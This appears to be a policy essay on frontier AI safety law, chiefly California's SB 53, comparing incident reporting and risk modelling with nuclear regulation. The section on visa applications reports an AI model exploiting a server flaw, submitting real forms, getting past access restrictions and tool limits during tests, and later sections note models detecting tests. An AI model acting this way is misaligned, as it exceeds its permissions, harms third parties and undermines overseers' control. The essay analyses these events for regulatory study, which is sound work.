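In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements, instead of submitting the Responsible Scaling Policy that had guided its decisions about dangerous capabilities since 2023. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

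One could read this as an early sign of the habit the Kemeny Commission found. Once a company has a separate document for compliance, it can also assign compliance its own staff and deadlines, and satisfy the state without changing anything its researchers do. Its ambitious promises are in the other document, which the attorney general cannot easily enforce.

However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a reason for limiting its own scope, which is to stay focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk and not expand "to address every obligation we face". This is a sensible precaution against the problem the Commission described, in which complex rules take up the attention engineers need for other dangers. A utility in 1979 would probably have been safer if it had kept a short list of what its own engineers feared most, separate from its NRC paperwork.

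An outsider could test the two readings. If the compliance document exists only to satisfy the law, decisions to delay or restrict a model should refer only to the voluntary policy, and changes to the compliance document should follow changes in the law. If the company relies on both documents, an incident should lead to changes in both. The two documents are also not fully separate in law. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A voluntary policy that the company had stopped following could fall under that ban.

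The clearest case of a loosened framework is ambiguous for the same reason. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had promised to hold back models until adequate safeguards were in place. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes how the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that earlier versions had tried to do both at once, and that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. It also added public goals that it would grade itself against.

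Anthropic had little legal need to weaken this document, because it had already chosen its other document to comply with SB 53. The timing still raises the suspicion that the law made firm promises too risky, but competition or real difficulty in measuring what a model can do could also explain the change. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true of the compliance framework, because a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not stop the developer from making the change.

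A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard it can be to enforce a standard that a company writes for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

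The company may well have been right about what it meant, but it had written the ambiguous rule that bound it and could rewrite that rule afterwards. The NRC had a version of this problem at Davis-Besse when it let FirstEnergy count compliance with an inspection code in its favour, although the utility had not written that code.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal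 real-world impact".

The company did not name the organisations, but officials did. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that a model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. Philadelphia police had received a false tip about a homicide.

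SB 53 required a report within 15 days only if these events met one of four conditions.

| Condition for a critical safety incident | The October cases |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this causes death or injury | Anthropic described nothing of the kind. |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The reported impact was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
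| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Neither Anthropic nor the officials reported any. |
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Getting around the fetching tool's limits comes closest, but it may not count as deception, and Anthropic considered the behaviour much less severe than earlier incidents. |

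Probably none of this had to be reported. New York's law was not yet in force. Nothing reported about these cases clearly meets the EU's definition of a serious incident, which requires an outcome such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The AI Office might be interested in the commands on the server as a security breach, but only if it considered the breach serious.

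Two other duties in SB 53 come closer. A developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that circumvent oversight, and must periodically send the state a summary of its assessments. A careful developer would mention the October cases there, since they involve a model getting around restrictions. It may not have to, depending on what it wrote in its framework and whether it considers such behaviour relevant to catastrophe.

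The federal government reacted more strongly than any of these laws required. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and fix them, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues pointed out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties were. Anthropic went further on one point without being ordered to, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

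Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. It would have missed a 72-hour reporting deadline and probably met a 15-day one. But the first visa application had gone undiscovered for more than four months, much longer than either deadline. SB 53 counts its deadline from when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents won't miss it.

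Finding incidents can take a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude and found no others as severe. A company gains nothing under any of the laws' incident deadlines by making this effort, and each additional search can only add to what it may have to explain.

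All four cases happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models also ran without the safeguards that released versions have, which is standard in such tests. Developers run these tests to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so the incidents resulted from safety checks themselves. Testing can also do harm at nuclear plants, as with the repeated starts of diesel generators.

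### Large pipe breaks and catastrophic harm

These events suggest an analogy with Three Mile Island. Before the 1979 accident, the NRC built its rules around the largest pipe break it could imagine, but the accident came from a small leak. SB 53's duties similarly depend on a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the first serious incidents after it took effect were far smaller. This is only an analogy, not a finding of the Kemeny Commission or of any study of AI law.

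The comparison is a fairly weak criticism of the frameworks. The NRC had sorted accidents by cause, and operators who prepared for a large break did not learn how to handle a small leak. SB 53 sorts mainly by consequence. A model that escapes from a test and files a visa application gets out in much the same way as one that escapes and attacks a power grid, so a precaution against the second, such as properly disconnecting the test from the internet, would also prevent the first. Another difference is that a small leak could melt the core, whereas most small AI incidents probably have no comparable path to a disaster.

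The criticism applies much better to incident reporting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 escapes causes enough harm to be reportable, and that developers have 100 escapes in a year. The state would then have about a 90% chance of receiving no reports. If the number of escapes doubled to 200, that chance would still be 82%. An office that received every case would see the increase at once. The NRC learned to count precursors for this reason, but SB 53 excludes nearly all of them from reporting.

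The words "single incident" leave another gap. A model that did $1 million of damage in each of 2,000 unrelated incidents would cause $2 billion in losses, but no one incident would come near the threshold.

There is a case for a high reporting threshold. Before 1979 the NRC received more event reports than it could use, and the one from Davis-Besse went unused in its files. If California required a report of every odd action by every model, the volume could overwhelm a small office. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) count how the state sorts incident information among the choices that will shape the law for years, but they also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information. A middle course would require reports of unauthorised access to outside systems and of models defeating their own restrictions, whatever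 the damage. That would have covered the Hugging Face hack and much of the October report. The governor's November recommendations would also expand incident reporting.

Other law may cover some of what SB 53 leaves out, since SB 53 expressly adds to existing duties rather than replacing them. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

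### Why the laws may still be a good start

The strongest objection is that the Kemeny Commission was complaining about too many rules, and AI developers have had almost none. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 can be read in half an hour, so complying with it is unlikely to absorb all of anyone's attention. Before 2026, no law dealt specifically with American developers that broke their promises by ignoring their own safety frameworks.

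The Legislature also had a practical reason to start with documents. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Anthropic endorsed the bill and said it would formalise what many companies already did and attach penalties. A rule that mostly requires current practice does little to improve the best companies, but it sets a minimum standard for the others and keeps the best from lowering their standards unnoticed.

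The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI develops too quickly for prescriptive rules, so lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to be open about what they do. Singer and colleagues add that governments must either act early and risk locking bad policies into law, or wait and leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence later rules will need. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but the history of nuclear regulation independently supports the argument. The NRC wrote detailed rules for large pipe breaks before it had a good estimate of which accidents were likely, and spent decades correcting them.

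The records are already useful. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because OpenAI had published a standard and the law had made it binding. Researchers can now compare successive versions of a company's framework and read its reason for each change. Utilities in the 1970s left no equivalent account of what they thought was dangerous.

This reply is convincing about whether to have such laws. It is less convincing about their effect on companies' habits, because people can treat even a short rule as sufficient. The two valves at Three Mile Island were exempt because of a category that nobody was responsible for questioning, not because the regulations were long. Under SB 53, the company draws up many of the categories itself. The volume of requirements may also grow. Illinois has enacted its own law, New York's new office can write further rules, and a developer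 that also sells in Europe has the Code to satisfy. If each requires a slightly different document about the same risks, companies will need people whose whole job is to keep the documents consistent.

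## What an outcome-based AI safety law would need

California, New York and the European Union largely leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. A legislator who wanted the law to set a limit would need several things that the NRC had, or slowly acquired, when it wrote performance-based rules for reactors:

- an agreed outcome that someone can measure, such as leakage from a containment building
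- a model of how accidents happen, to show how much that outcome matters
- failure records, to estimate how often a valve sticks or a pump fails to start
- designs that change slowly enough for old records to stay relevant
- a regulator able to check a company's estimate
- fixed rules underneath, in case the estimate is wrong

### An outcome to measure

Most AI developers use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use ability as a stand-in for risk, without stating how likely harm is or how bad it would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on expressing its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. That developer had described severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions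 of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for it.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out what three developers had published on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic had no threshold. It had left the question open in an earlier policy and dropped the category in February 2026. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

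Anterola and colleagues propose converting such thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. The difference is the harm AI adds, which they then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model.

Their example starts from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year with full public access. If cybercrime losses were $100 billion, the permitted exposure would be roughly 7.5%, and if they were $1 trillion, it would be roughly 0.75%. The authors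 chose most of the other inputs as illustrations. They took the $1 billion threshold from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total.

They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on measuring harm and proposed watching for an abrupt change in the rate of AI progress.

Many developers try to avoid the question of total harm by estimating "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines. Suppose ten models in a row each add 10% to the yearly damage from cyberattacks, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, while total damage rises by about 160% (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). The NRC dealt with a similar problem by making each utility track the cumulative effect of its changes,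 but no single AI developer can do that for the whole industry.

### A model of how harm happens

Reactor analysts can draw event trees because they know the reactor's parts. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this method does not transfer directly to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates, developers keep changing the network through further training, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed. The researchers compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

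In the adapted method, assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the actions its surroundings allow and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these to possible harms, then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude. They must also write down their assumptions.

Broad probability bands suit the evidence, but a regulator could hardly use them to enforce a limit. If a harm requires four steps, and the top of each step's band is ten times the bottom, the top of the combined range will be 10,000 times the bottom. The method is more useful for finding the step that would be easiest to block. Reactor studies likewise ranked remedies more reliably than they estimated total risk.

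The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what that is. One unsolved problem is that a risk model's inputs affect one another. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and most current models assume that none are.

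In an invented example, half of all firms are careless. Attackers break into these firms 90% of the time and, once inside, run their software 80% of the time. For the other half, which are careful, the figures are 30% and 20%. Multiplying the averages, 60% and 50%, gives 30%, but attackers complete both steps 39% of the time because firms that fail at one step tend to fail at the next.

A safety case is a structured argument of the kind British reactor operators write, and it does not need a single number. A template cited in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) rests on "cyber inability", meaning that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The evidence for this is necessarily incomplete, because even if testers fail to get an attack out of a model, someone else might succeed. Wisakanto and colleagues add that developers may define the conditions of use too narrowly, and that one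 false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and risk models as complementary, with the risk model supplying evidence for the argument, though this would help only if the risk model's numbers were sound.

### A ransomware estimate, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs break in through flaws in software exposed to the internet, steal data, encrypt what is left and demand a ransom. The paper first estimates the yearly damage without AI.

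They began with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by larger groups, and extrapolated that total largely from one supplier, LockBit. They assumed that about 200 affiliates were gangs of the right size, that 40% of these gangs attacked businesses of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. This left 9.3 gangs, which they rounded to ten.

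Three rough methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year per gang, and the figure chosen was 200. An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes nine steps, each of which may fail: breaking in, running its software, gaining administrator rights, mapping the network, reaching other machines, collecting data, keeping control of its software, sending the data out, and encrypting the victim's files.

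0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The total expected cost is about $0.8 million.

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Nine human experts then estimated how each input in the ransomware scenario would change if the gangs had unrestricted use of an AI model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. But the detailed figures below come from a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating experts with five different professional backgrounds.

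| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The figure without AI multiplies the most likely value of each input, while the table gives the peak of a lopsided distribution from 100,000 simulations. The two are not directly comparable, so the first row does not mean that AI adds only $1 million.

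In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. A legal limit of $1 billion a year would fall inside both ranges, so a regulator could not use them to tell whether gangs with either kind of AI would exceed it. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

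### Comparing the evidence with a reactor study's

Like the stuck-valve sequence in a reactor study, the ransomware estimate combines a frequency, a chain of probabilities and a consequence. It also relies on expert judgment where records are lacking. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the approach in full, notes that the nuclear industry does the same.

Reactor analysts, however, can often calculate a failure rate from test records. If a valve sticks 3 times in 300 tests, anyone can check the records and repeat the tests. Murray and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that a gang manages to run its software, with a range of 20% to 90%, by combining surveys of how many firms use antivirus and monitoring tools with their own reasoning, not by counting attempts. Such attempts are hard to count because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims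 often hide attacks that succeed.

Some of the other inputs are just as uncertain. Estimates of the share of ransomware cases that involve stolen data range from 30% to 96%. If 80% of the gangs both stole and encrypted data, instead of 40%, the total would double. Other doubtful inputs matter much less. To get the average ransom, the authors multiplied a reported $106,000 by about five because they suspected it was not a true mean, but without that adjustment the total would fall by only about a sixth.

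The estimate also implies about 13 successful attacks a year per gang. Figures for two ransomware suppliers suggest 3 to 6 per affiliate, but the authors also inferred 3 or 4 per person from their sources, or 30 to 40 for a gang of ten. The difference depends largely on whether an "affiliate" is a gang or one criminal, which is unclear from the records.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave an upper bound about six times its best estimate, and reviewers thought even that bound understated the uncertainty. In the first row of the ransomware table, the 95th percentile is 17 times the most likely value.

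The ransomware estimate predicts about 130 successful attacks a year, so complete records could confirm or refute it in about a year. By contrast, confirming that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. But cybersecurity lacks complete records. According to Jackson and colleagues, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether AI played a part in an attack. They also warn that attacks without AI are becoming harder to find, so researchers are losing the baseline they need to measure what AI adds. A law that required victims and developers to report these details would probably improve future estimates more than one that demanded an estimate now. It would help much less with estimates of biological attacks, which are too rare to count.

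### Tests that go out of date

An AI risk analysis could be obsolete in less than a year. Part 53 requires reactor operators to update theirs at least every five years. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%, and by July 2026 the best score was about 93%. Murray and colleagues had treated a model that solved every task as a future case, and models came close to that on Cybench within nine months, though BountyBench remained much harder.

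A test can also fail because its subject behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned that AI models may also detect tests, and that developers may tune models to score well. A pump cannot detect a test, though its owner might prepare it specially for an inspection.

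### A fixed floor, and someone to check it

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard that does not depend on their dollar estimates. A model would need stronger safeguards if, with a fixed amount of computing, it at least sometimes completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had done so. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 according to one report and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

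The law must set the amount of computing used in the test. Otherwise, a developer could pass by using too little, since a tenfold increase improved some models' progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

The statistical part of the proposal is less convincing. The rule would apply only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger it. But with the method the proposal names, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. The opposite error, missing a model that can succeed, is more dangerous. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With 30 attempts, that chance would fall to about 4%.

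An outside laboratory could already run this test. Checking a developer's safeguards is harder, because the regulator would need to know how often false customers get through identity checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how secure the model's weights are. Anterola and colleagues describe their standard as verifiable but not yet enforceable, because no official body has the power to demand such evidence for a standard shared by all companies. The NRC had that power at Davis-Besse, but its staff still approved an estimate that left out corrosion. A new AI regulator would need its own analysts as well as legal powers.

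### One duty in three forms

The following rules all try to stop an AI model from helping with serious cyberattacks. The wording and limits are invented.

| Form | What the law would require | How a developer could comply without safety |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Block every request that contains known attack code. | The filter stops security staff who are analysing an attack, while attackers ask for new code in harmless-looking pieces. |
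| Outcome-based | Show that the model adds no more than $100 million a year to ransomware losses. | The developer chooses favourable inputs for its estimate. |
| Mixed | An independent laboratory tests the model without safeguards. If it completes a full attack, the laboratory must then fail to get one out of the public version in 300 attempts. The developer must also report all confirmed misuse. | The developer trains the model to resist the laboratory's known methods, or looks for misuse so rarely that it has little to report. |

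Filters like the prescriptive one hindered Hugging Face's security staff in July 2026.

The outcome-based rule is even easier to satisfy on paper. Suppose a model doubles the gangs' success rate and changes nothing else. By the calculation above, it adds $102 million a year and breaks the limit. If the developer uses the original 9.3 gangs instead of rounding up to ten, the estimate falls to $95 million and the model complies. A regulator could hardly call either figure dishonest, because the published range for the number of gangs is one to 40.

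The mixed rule is better because outsiders produce the main evidence, and 300 failed attempts in a row would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer would also have to detect and block repeated attempts. None of the three rules would stop an attacker from switching to another company's model.

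### Which kind of rule to start with

Fixed requirements make sense for dangers that engineers already understand. A law could require developers to disconnect hacking tests from the internet and have a second person confirm the disconnection. An inspector could verify this without a theory of how AI causes catastrophes. A configuration error caused the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and such a check might have caught it.

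*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett and colleagues, recommends starting mostly with broad principles for less familiar dangers and making them more specific as knowledge grows. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but the paper recommends pairing them with close oversight and an urgent effort to build the regulator's expertise. Without that expertise, a principle can stay as vague as the NRC's demand for an "extremely low probability" of leaks.

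Management-based rules are a third option. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) places almost all Western AI regulation in this category, whether mandatory or voluntary. Coglianese and Lazer support such rules because results are sometimes too hard to monitor. Their argument also counts against performance-based rules for AI, since nobody can yet measure the results that matter most. The nuclear record gives management-based rules some support, because plants reported fewer events after their owners had searched them for weaknesses. An AI law could make such a search more demanding by letting officials reject a poor plan, as meat inspectors can.

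Somebody has to judge those plans, which is the case for permanent supervision by expert staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a government could afford something similar. Supervisors who stay with one company can ask for new evidence when the technology changes, without waiting for a new rule. But they may also come to share the company's outlook or hope for a job there. Their presence alone is also not enough, as the case of the NRC's resident inspector at Davis-Besse showed.

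Liability would avoid the need for an agreed risk model, because courts would make developers pay for harm after it happened. It works best when damage is moderate and traceable, since victims would have to prove that AI contributed to the harm. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. It would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers would need the same missing data to set a price.

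These approaches can work together. The riskiest combination would be a broad principle with a weak supervisor, because the developer would then decide both what the principle meant and whether it had complied.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four areas, only one of which is domestic safety regulation. The others are the early years of nuclear technology, international security, and international institutions.

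Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private groups do much of the research. Experts disagree about its dangers, and it is developing quickly and unpredictably.

Some of these objections matter much more for arms control than for a safety law. A treaty inspector may struggle to find a hidden AI project, but a domestic regulator mostly deals with large, known companies. Disagreement about risk is not new, since the Reactor Safety Study's estimates differed from earlier ones. The breadth of AI's uses is a stronger objection, because reactor regulators could concentrate on one kind of disaster, the release of radioactive material. The speed of change in AI is probably the strongest objection, because it undermines failure records, tests and fixed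 rules.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. People can use it to find concepts, avoid policies that failed and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but her review cannot show how often the lessons are right, because she included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. That would tend to leave out authors who found nothing in it to recommend.

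The ransomware estimate also has to account for attackers, who look for the weakest part of a system and change methods when a defence improves. Past success rates are therefore a poorer guide to deliberate attacks than to mechanical faults such as a failed relief valve. For AI misuse, the mock attacks that test the guards at nuclear plants may be a better model than core damage frequency, provided that someone other than the developer runs the attacks on the developer's defences.
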